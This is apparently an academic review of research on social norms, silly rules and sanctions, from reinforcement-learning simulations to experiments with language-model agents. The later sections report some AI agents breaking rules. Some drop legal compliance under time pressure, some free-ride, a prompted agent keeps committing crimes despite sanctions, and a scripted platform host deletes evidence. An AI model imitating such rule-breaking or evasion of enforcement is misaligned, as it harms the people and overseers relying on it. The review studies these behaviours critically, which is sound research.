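In Hadfield and Weingast's model, Anna and Ben would never boycott a seller to uphold a silly rule, meaning one whose content has no direct effect on anybody's welfare. Real communities enforce many such rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. On nine foraging trips, Awá men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke even the feathers, which seems to have no practical benefit, and they use only dark ones. The one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much too long gets mocked, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

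Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules let people check whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, a group has a fixed set of rules that all its members know. Members meet in random pairs, with one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, and in each meeting an outsider has a chance to break one of the rules. Some members are punishers, who always punish a violation they witness as bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small part of their payoff in every meeting to signal that they are punishers, and the outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is one.

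The victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 when he breaks it. Obeying or breaking a silly rule doesn't change the victim's score. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they have met. They can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. Staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers, ignoring any points lost to signalling.

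Suppose 60% of a group are punishers, and a member's experience is equivalent to having seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. One more non-punisher lowers her estimate from 60% to 30/51, or about 59%, so she stays. But if newcomers have unsettled the group, her experience may count as only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Her estimate is still 60%, but one more non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may leave a group that is worth staying in. Meetings about silly rules let her see more bystanders without risking a point.

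The model adds silly meetings without reducing the number of important ones. If signalling does not lower payoffs, members of a group with enough silly rules lose almost nothing by starting without knowing the share of punishers. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings before deciding whether to stay, where d is the share of meetings that involve a silly rule. If d is 0.99, she watches 10 meetings, of which an average of 0.1 are important. As d approaches 1, the number of meetings she watches grows without limit, while the expected number of important ones falls towards zero.

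Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 members with a signalling cost. When 60% were punishers but members had lost confidence in their estimates, about three-quarters of the groups with nine silly meetings for every important one survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps. This counts as a success in the model because members were better off leaving.

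Silly rules stop helping when signalling costs too much. A member is the victim in half of her important meetings, so with 60% punishers she gains an average of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 points from each important meeting. A punisher also pays the signalling cost in all the silly meetings in between, so the highest cost at which she gains by staying falls as silly rules multiply:

| Share of meetings about silly rules | Meetings for each important one | Highest cost per meeting at which a punisher gains by staying |
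|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.01 |

The simulations fit this arithmetic. At a cost of 0.02, with members confident in their estimates, groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. Silly rules brought no benefit in these runs, whatever the cost, because members had little left to learn. For groups whose members have lost confidence, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say only that the cost must be low enough for silly rules to help. They show the worthless groups collapsing quickly at a cost of 0.0005.

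The model assumes that anyone who enforces a silly rule will also enforce an important one. Axelrod's metanorms game made a similar assumption, since a single trait controlled both punishing defectors and punishing those who failed to punish them. In a town where people scolded every breach of the dress code but ignored theft, a newcomer who judged by the scolding would wrongly expect theft to be punished. If the assumption holds, however, artificial agents could weaken a community's norms without breaking any important rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether adding many self-driving cars that ignored drivers' silly rules would give human drivers less evidence about whether anyone still enforces the important ones.

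### The berry game

Members in that model never have to learn how to punish, but reinforcement-learning agents have to learn it from scratch in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (PNAS, 2022). These agents see coloured pixels and at first move at random.

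Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collect berries in a small two-dimensional world. The berries come in 24 types, each with its own colour, and one type is poisonous. Every berry is worth 4 points, but a hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous one, the berries it eats become worth only 1 point each. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so its learning algorithm has difficulty identifying the one responsible. Berries are plentiful, so the agents have little reason to compete for them.

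Each agent can also fire a beam that takes 35 points from another agent, nearly the value of nine healthy berries. The agent that fires loses 20 points if the beam hits. In two of the three conditions, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and transfers the 35 points to the punisher, for a net gain of 15.

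| | No rules | Poisonous berry forbidden | Poisonous berry and one harmless berry forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time agents spent poisoned | Did not fall | Fell | Fell further |
| Punishment of marked agents | No agents to punish | Rose, then fell | Rose higher, then fell |
| The group's total reward | Lowest once early training was over | Higher than with no rules | Highest for part of the middle of training |

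Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With a rule against eating it, they lost 35 points soon after doing so, which was much easier to learn from than a delayed loss. The rule was still beneficial after subtracting the points lost to punishment, which removes 20 points from the total each time an agent uses it correctly.

Forbidding a harmless berry as well helped further. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that populations with this silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The populations first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid forbidden berries. Punishing an offender takes the same skill whichever rule was broken, so a second forbidden berry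 gave the agents more practice, and once punishment was reliable, every agent learned sooner what to avoid.

To check this explanation, Köster and colleagues stopped the agents' training and put them one at a time into a room containing only a berry or a marked player. Agents from the silly-rule populations were slower to approach the poisonous berry and quicker to hit the marked player. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more at the start of training later spent much less time poisoned (correlation −0.79). The correlation in the silly-rule populations was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

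The 2020 version also varied the game, and the silly rule tended to help more when there were more types of berry or the poison took longer to act, but the pattern was uneven. Köster and colleagues also found that some populations with only the important rule went back to punishing indiscriminately after learning not to, while those with the silly rule did not.

The silly rule helps here for a different reason than in the 2018 model, where members already knew how to punish and needed evidence about one another. If it helps by giving agents practice at punishing, any other source of practice should work too, such as a training period in which the environment marks agents at random. The experiment therefore shows one thing silly rules can do for a group of learners, but it is weaker evidence about why human societies have so many of them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that higher payoffs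 in the simulation do not prove that silly rules evolved for this reason.

The payoffs also limit what the experiment can show about punishment. Unlike punishers in the public goods game, these agents gain from punishing correctly. An agent earns 15 points for a correct punishment, almost as much as four berries, and loses 20 for a mistaken one. Punishing therefore raises its score on average if the probability that its target is marked is above 20/35, or about 57%. Like the official in Törbel who kept half of the fines, the punisher benefits personally from punishing. There is no second-order free riding because no agent gains by leaving punishment to others.

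The environment also defines which acts count as offences. It marks every offender correctly and shows the mark to every agent that can see the offender, so the agents cannot disagree about whether an offence has taken place. Köster and colleagues compare this to the law of medieval Iceland, although the Icelanders had to argue their cases first. The researchers are open about both features and say that they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for punishing. The study therefore tests whether agents can learn to enforce a given classification when they are rewarded for it, but not why anyone would enforce one when doing so left them worse off.

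### Learning what the group punishes

The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learn the classification instead of being given it ready-made. Each agent has a classifier, a second neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The classifier learns from a public record of every time one agent had another within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a shared database of times when drivers did or did not honk at one another.

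The agents also have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. If p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the group would punish, an agent that fires its beam receives an extra reward of

+α if p ≥ 0.5, and −β if p < 0.5.

In most of the experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost twice as much reward for punishing out of line with the group as it gained for punishing in line with it. This builds into the reward Henrich and Boyd's tendency to copy the majority. It also gives the agents a way to learn from sanctions on others, which is difficult for standard reinforcement-learning agents. But an agent still learns to comply mainly by being punished.

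One of the two test environments has 16 agents and berries in three colours. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour grows, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Red berries are worth 2 points to half of the agents and green berries are worth 2 points to the other half, while any other berry is worth 1 point to them. Every agent earns more in the short run by eating than by planting. The other environment has two types of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up the same type. In both, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and agents that have been eating without working turn grey.

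Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm, A3C, but had no extra reward for punishing with the group. The agents with the extra reward were better at settling on one berry or one type of pollution, and their groups earned more, even though the totals included losses from punishment and left out the extra reward. They fired their beams about as often as the others in the berry environment and more often in the pollution environment. The improvement therefore came from a change in whom they punished. In the berry environment, agents that planted the group's main colour were less likely to be hit than those that planted another colour or nothing.

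Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If everyone eats red or green berries, half of the agents get 2 points per berry and half get 1, an average of 1.5. If everyone eats blue berries, they all get 1. A few early accidents can produce this outcome. If several agents happen to plant blue and others hit the ones that plant nothing, the classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the extra reward then reinforces the pattern. Blue is still better than no common colour, but Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Boyd and Richerson's mathematics allows the same kind of outcome, and here it arose among agents learning from experience.

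The norms were also fragile. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after a set amount of training. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the pollution environment, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once an offence becomes rare, it no longer appears in the record, so the classifier stops predicting that the group will punish it. Norms collapsed for a related reason in the long runs of Axelrod's simulation. When agents could learn only from sanctions they had seen themselves, they still did better than the A3C agents, but not as well as with the full public record.

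Building a record like this from human behaviour would be risky, because every silence counts as approval. A classifier trained on the bystanders in the Athens underground, most of whom kept quiet, would learn that Athenians approve of littering. Agents also use the beam to drive rivals away from berries, and those shots are wrongly recorded as disapproval. As at the school with the bully's bench, a blow alone doesn't show whether its target did anything wrong.

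### Inferring norms from what people give up

Agents can also learn norms without seeing any sanctions. If a hungry person repeatedly walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, an observer may conclude that taking them is forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that reason like this. Each agent starts with 68 possible norms and assumes that the others share whichever of them are real. It works out how another agent would probably act if a given norm existed, compares this with what the other agent does, and adjusts its belief by Bayes' rule:

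new odds = old odds × (probability of the action if the norm exists) / (probability of the action if it does not).

Suppose the observer starts 5% sure that taking a neighbour's apples is forbidden, which is odds of 1 to 19. If people walk past the apples 90% of the time when there is a norm against taking them and 30% of the time when there isn't, the odds triple each time the observer sees someone walk past. After six such observations the odds are 729 to 19, and the observer is more than 97% sure.

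A newcomer among three experienced agents learned most of their five norms within 300 time steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that learning norms by trial and error takes millions. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. For example, some newcomers concluded that they must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the experienced agents had never done so. Those agents had always cleaned the river before it got that dirty. Newcomers also tended to miss a norm that farmers must pay the cleaner, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

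A rebuke would help with both mistakes, since the others would presumably criticise a farmer who did not pay but not an agent that moved near a dirty river. The experiments had no rebukes or other sanctions. Agents complied because the researchers had given them an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. Three newcomers with no experienced agents to copy still converged on shared norms, many of them silly. Under a sanctioning theory, these would not be norms, since none of the agents disapproved of anything.

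When agents died and were replaced by newcomers, populations kept some norms and lost others. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 time steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all the others. Duties that applied only to cleaners or farmers could disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a newcomer had only one other agent in the same role to learn from.

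Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions could enter their model in two ways, as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to comply with it. A researcher could adjust the strength of each separately. This would test the information and cost views more cleanly than was possible in the day-care centres, though only for agents built to respond in both ways.

### From these agents to language models

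In all four simulations, the designers supplied the motive for punishing or complying:

| Simulation | How agents know what is wrong | Why they punish or comply |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Every member knows the rules | Punishers always punish |
| Köster and colleagues | The environment marks offenders | Hitting a marked agent earns points |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | They learn it from past sanctions | Punishing with the group earns a bonus |
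| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | They infer it from conduct | Breaking a norm they believe in has an internal cost |

The simulations therefore cannot show whether language-model agents would punish others when doing so leaves the punisher worse off, or whether being punished would change their behavior. A language-model agent that reads "you have lost 35 points" receives the penalty only as text, so it may not respond as the agents in the berry game did.

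The berry-game agents are also a poor guide to language-model agents because they learned differently. They began with no idea of punishment and trained for about a billion time steps. A language model has already been trained on many descriptions of people breaking rules and being told off, and its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. It may not need practice in recognising offenders, so a silly rule would not help it in the same way. The 2018 model might apply more directly, because any agent that can count how often others enforce a rule, including a language-model agent with a good memory, could learn from silly rules.

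The results are more relevant where developers train language models together by reinforcement learning. The berry game suggests that agents would learn to punish marked offenders if rewarded for it, but someone would still have to mark the right agents. The groups that settled on blue berries show that rewarding agents for punishing in line with the majority can entrench a norm that suits none of them. In a DeepMind blog post about the berry game, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that such simulations are useful where nobody knows in advance how individual choices combine to produce payoffs. This is a good reason to use simulations to look for unexpected outcomes, such as the blue-berry norm, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions about a particular system.

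*Normative Modules* (2024) tests language-model agents on a problem from this line of work. Several institutions announce which acts are acceptable, and an agent has to work out which institution, if any, the rest of the group follows. Agents with an added component for reasoning about institutions and other agents' behaviour identified the right institution faster than agents without it. They were also better at ignoring an institution that nobody else obeyed. The other members of the group followed fixed programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group of only language-model agents would settle on an institution to follow.

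## Experiments on whether language-model agents respond to sanctions

The agents in the berry game had to learn to punish from scratch, but a language-model agent can read the rules of a game and punish another player in the first round. Researchers can therefore repeat the public goods experiments with models in place of students. They have asked whether the agents will pay to sanction one another and whether a sanction changes what its target does next.

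### Who pays to punish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran public goods games in which seven agents, all using the same model, played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave its target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The prompt named the game and explained the payoffs but gave the agents no goal.

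| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

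The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1-mini agents often free-rode, explaining that this maximised their own payoff, and on average they earned slightly less than if nobody had contributed. This is a warning about the models tested, but it does not show that reasoning models in general behave this way. Every reasoning model in the study came from OpenAI, o1-preview played only one game, and all of the models date from early 2025 or before.

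All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas players in the 2006 experiment with people that inspired the design used 1.66 punishments for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. However, the Llama agents had no free riders to punish, so their low rate of punishment is weak evidence of how they would have treated one. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises the same problem about language-model sellers that keep prices high. Each seller may be ready to punish a price cut or may just habitually charge high prices, and nobody can tell which until one of them cuts its price.

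In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o agents watch a player keep all of a $10 stake instead of sharing it. Each agent could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Agents without a persona punished every time. Their responses varied only after the researchers wrote different backgrounds and personalities into the prompts. Agents punished less when nobody would find out, but many still punished. In people, this would suggest that reputation is only part of the motive, but GPT-4o may have been imitating the people in published accounts of such experiments.

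Agents can also punish the wrong behaviour. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) looked for Axelrod's metanorm, the punishment of those who fail to punish cheats, among agents that could discuss what to do. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, report that the metanorm did emerge. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and they punished anyone who punished cheating. Vallinder and Hughes let agents in a donation game give up some of their own resources to punish others. According to Anagnou and Salge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that it lost resources.

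### Punishment without the usual benefit

St. Gallen students contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round with punishment than without it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the same game to open-weight Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. At every size, the models contributed less in the final round with punishment than without it, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

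Teo calls the models static players because they seem to choose a way of playing when they recognise the type of game and then hardly adjust it. Without punishment, people's contributions fall from round to round, but the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, so punishment had no decline to prevent. It could still have raised contributions, since the largest model contributed only 8 of its 20 tokens in the last round.

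Agents at three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more heavily than low ones, while agents using the largest model did the opposite. Revenge does not seem to explain this, since the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo warns that the pattern of who was punished was unstable, and that the software counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish.

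The prompts also limit what the experiment shows about sanctions as information. The printed examples for the contribution decision list past contributions and earnings but do not mention punishment. An agent may therefore have seen a sanction only as lower earnings, with no sign that anyone disapproved.

Teo tried four names for the same penalty and found no consistent order among them, so he attributes the lower contributions to the cost of the sanctions rather than the word "punishment". This conclusion seems too strong, because one mid-sized model contributed 12.6 tokens when the penalty was called a punishment and 16.0 when it was called a fee. That difference is larger than the one between having punishment and not having it. Either the name mattered in ways that varied between models, or the results were too noisy to separate the effect of the name from that of the cost.

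### A fine in the instructions

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as Penny, a chatbot that helps a company's staff choose suppliers. A staff member needs toner, which costs $2,800 from the cheapest supplier and $5,200 from the cheapest one with an environmental certificate, which also takes longer to deliver. Penny's standing instructions mention a state regulation about such purchases. Depending on the version, they command Penny to use certified suppliers, neutrally note that the regulation exists, or describe it as optional.

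The instructions also described one of four levels of enforcement: no fine, an unlikely fine of $2,400, a possible fine of $4,800, or a likely fine of $7,200. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the smallest fine costs the company $480 on average, while ignoring the regulation saves it $2,400. The researchers ran each combination 25 times. They compared three explanations of compliance: deterrence, in which the expected fine matters; legitimacy, in which the authority behind the rule matters; and expressive theories, in which law and other people's conduct signal what is acceptable.

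| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine | Neutral statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

The percentages show how often each model chose a certified supplier. A few models, including Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied almost regardless of wording or fines, which fits the legitimacy theory. Under a command, Gemini's compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. The higher compliance with the larger fine fits deterrence better, but deterrence does not explain why Gemini complied more with no fine than with a small one.

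Okamoto and colleagues compare this to the day-care centres in Haifa, where a small fine led parents to arrive later. Again, the fine may have looked like a price, or a sign that breaking the rule was safe, because Penny's instructions also called a fine unlikely. Since the amount and likelihood of the fine rose together, the experiment cannot separate their effects either.

Some models complied much more often when told that someone else had been sanctioned. With a neutral statement and the small fine, adding to the instructions that regulators had fined another company raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. Both the information view and the cost view can explain this, and Okamoto and colleagues accept that all three of their theories can too.

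Time pressure could eliminate almost all compliance. When the employee said that the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral statement and small fine. Telling Penny to obey the law regardless of what users asked raised compliance, but eight of the twelve models still did much worse under time pressure.

Nobody penalised Penny in these trials, and any fine would have fallen on the company. *MemeEconomy* (2026) examines what agents do after a penalty. Its agents competed for points by choosing content to post, and a moderator could remove harmful posts. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. The study concludes that removal does not deter. However, the agents that most often choose harmful content also have the most posts removed, so they are overrepresented in the first figure.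 That figure could therefore be higher than the second even if each agent became slightly more careful after a removal.

### A town with a police station

In Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, ten agents live in a town for 15 simulated days. They can work, talk, vote and make laws, but also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and burn down buildings. The company ran the simulation once with each of four models and once with a mixture. The results ranged from stable government to the death of all ten agents within four days in the town that ran on xAI's Grok. Agents could report crimes to the police, but the reports had no effect, so these runs did not test sanctions.

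Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a smaller version of the town, CoordX World, and added enforcement. They used a single Grok model throughout because Grok's town had been the most violent. Their four studies had 79 main runs, each lasting two or three simulated days, and they registered their hypotheses before each study began. In pilot runs, they had adjusted the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement produced at least ten crimes a day.

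The studies compared prevention, in which software rejected a crime before it took effect, with deterrence, in which the crime went ahead and a victim or witness could report it. If the report succeeded, the offender lost Influence, a score that determined how much an agent earned at work. In one version of deterrence, accurate reports succeeded only some of the time, at rates based on Australian crime statistics. In the other, a signed record of every action ensured that accurate reports always succeeded.

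| Five runs of each | Crimes | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study: no enforcement | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Second study: deterrence with uncertain proof | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Second study: deterrence with a signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Second study: prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third study: deterrence with uncertain proof | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| Third study: deterrence with a signed record | 118 | 39 | 36 |

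Prevention had to produce zero crimes because the software blocked them all, but it only stops the actions it covers. In one run of the first study, where the software allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and started punching.

In the second study, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere, and the signed record then did better in four of five pairs of runs. But sanctions had no visible effect on the main offender, Anchor, who committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, compared with Anchor's overall average of about one crime every two hours across the ten runs.

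Anchor's profile, which came from Emergence World, contained instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". In its stated reasoning, Anchor treated reports against it as further conflict. The experiment therefore largely tested whether a penalty could stop an agent from following its instructions.

The penalty was also too weak to deter a self-interested offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 Influence and that a successful report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 even if every report succeeded. The expected loss would have exceeded the gain only if they had reported more than 38%. However, Anchor may not have been weighing gains and losses at all, since removing the effects of Influence in the second study did not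 clearly reduce crime.

The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 with the signed record. They may have responded to the threat of punishment, but their prompts also differed, because only agents in the second group read that a reported crime was always proven. Reporting was also dangerous, since offenders in the third study committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

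The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation run the platform. There were no crimes when this host was honest. When it cheated, it allowed its own agents' crimes and deleted the evidence. Anchor committed 71 crimes, all 42 complaints failed, and all 55 false reports against innocent agents succeeded. When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions.

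Those results follow almost entirely from the rules of the simulation, and the cheating was scripted. The agents' reactions were less predictable. Complaints from the other two organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected victims to give up on a system that never helped them. Nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents.

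Two of the three authors designed the CoordX protocol, which supplies the signed record, and all three designed the rules that reject crimes, so they were testing their own work. They published their code, data and every run, which makes the work easier to check. The study used one model family and had one dominant offender, whose prompt called for conflict, so it is weak evidence that sanctions fail with language-model agents in general. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe.

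### Can a newcomer learn from other agents' mistakes?

Anchor's prompt explained how the town enforced its rules, but a newcomer to a community often has to work out the rules. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* conjectures that newcomers will pick up existing norms, even if they only see others being sanctioned.

Cross and colleagues tested agents much like the actors in that theory. In their second experiment, GPT-4o agents played a public goods game with new partners each round. Sending gossip to a player's future partners raised contributions. People contribute still more when they can also vote to exclude someone, but the agents did so only after the researchers added a question to their prompts about how to maximise long-term earnings, which directed attention to what they would lose if excluded. Neither of the study's experiments put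 a newcomer into a group with an established norm.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, directly tested whether language-model agents respond to sanctions. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten agents, including the newcomer, go about their business. The place has one hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see for one time step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while carrying out its own task. The researchers then test the newcomer in new situations, where it succeeds if it completes the task without breaking the rule.

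Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the rule rather than following it. The human figure of 88% counts only the best performance on each rule, so the comparison favors humans.

The models learned mostly from their own sanctions. Their stated beliefs about the rule improved less after another agent received a red cross, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but dropped the belief only when it received a red cross itself.

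This counts against the more ambitious part of the conjecture, at least for these models. A newcomer that learns mainly from being punished has to break a norm first, and it will learn slowly in a community that rarely punishes anyone. The test also covers only half of what the framework means by adopting a norm, because newcomers could only move or wait and could not sanction anyone.

However, the models did not simply copy the other agents. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. *Reading the Room* (2026) sets a similar problem in conversation. For example, a group might exclude anyone who leaves out a smiley face, while one member happens to write in lower case. A newcomer has to copy only the smiley face.

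### Whose stakes?

Language-model agents can settle on a shared convention without punishing one another. In a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge describe, agents in populations of 24 met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five meetings, yet every population came to share a name, and different populations settled on different names.

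The agents were told in the prompt that mismatched players would be "PUNISHED", but the game's rules set the points, and no agent chose to take them away. Since every agent gained by matching, the result was a convention in Lewis's sense and needed no enforcement. A 2026 follow-up found that the convention was also less arbitrary than it looked. Above a certain population size, every population that agreed at all settled on the same word, because interaction amplified the model's existing biases. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

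Anagnou and Salge object that in experiments like these, the researchers decide what is at stake for the agents. A prompt that tells agents to maximise their points largely determines how they respond to losing them. Even a prompt that sets no goal may name the public goods game, which probably appears many times in the model's training data. Such experiments can show that language models can sustain norms, but not what would matter to them if nobody had assigned points. Researchers also set the payoffs in experiments on people, but they know much more about what people care about outside the laboratory.

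The objection applies most strongly to copies of famous experiments. It applies less to the arbitrary rules in *NormGym*, which no model could have memorised, although the researchers still decided that a red cross was bad. Penny had no score to maximise, but its instructions asked it to keep costs down, and Anchor's profile gave it a taste for conflict.

Some evidence suggests that training makes models sensitive to how others react to them. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2026 study of simulated meetings in which models voted after hearing colleagues argue for the other side. Five of the six models sided with those colleagues more often when others' reactions mattered, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret. Such a model might respond to disapproval that carried no other penalty. It might also apologise and continue the behaviour, so Anagnou and Salge recommend measuring what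 agents do after a sanction and ignoring what they say about it.

### Context, training and the operator

A sanction could change an agent's later conduct by entering its context, by shaping its training, or by getting the person or company that runs it to make changes. Almost all of these experiments test sanctions that enter the context. Such a sanction stops working when it drops out of the prompt, which is why newcomers in *NormGym* kept a permanent list of the violations they had seen. Other text in the prompt can also outweigh rules and sanctions. A line about an urgent order outweighed the regulation for Penny, and Anchor's profile outweighed any number of sanctions.

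Later training on past sanctions could make their lessons last and pass them on to every copy of the model. Anagnou and Salge accept that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people reward the answers they prefer, is a way of maintaining norms. They point out that once the model is in use, it no longer receives these rewards and keeps only the habits it learned from them.

Training a model to learn norms from sanctions is harder than training it to follow one norm. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on some of their rules and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents. They didn't try this with a larger model, which might do better.

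Sanctions on an agent can also affect its operator. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists penalties for agents that collude, including removing their tools, blocking their communication, and excluding them from a network. An operator who needs the agent to work has a reason to avoid these penalties even if the agent does not. The operator can also change the agent in ways that a rebuke cannot. For example, whoever ran Anchor could have deleted the sentence that told it to create conflict.

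Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts, contracts and regulators can still act on the organisations that run agents. But none of these experiments included an operator who could rewrite a prompt after being fined. The only operator that broke the rules was the cheating host, which was scripted to keep cheating no matter what anyone did to it.

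## Designing enforcement that agents cannot abuse

In CoordX World, every false report succeeded once the platform's host cheated. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows that false reports can also wreck enforcement on an honest platform. In its experiments, language-model agents compete for up to 15 rounds in one of three simulated settings. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on social media, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent may catch up to 100 fish a round, and the fishery closes permanently if fewer than 100 fish remain.

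Each agent's prompt lists the norms, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's rules for users and a United Nations code for fisheries. For example, the norms forbid deceptive advertisements and require agents to report their catches honestly. Agents also read that everyone is responsible for reporting violations and that a report may get the accused agent banned. A banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

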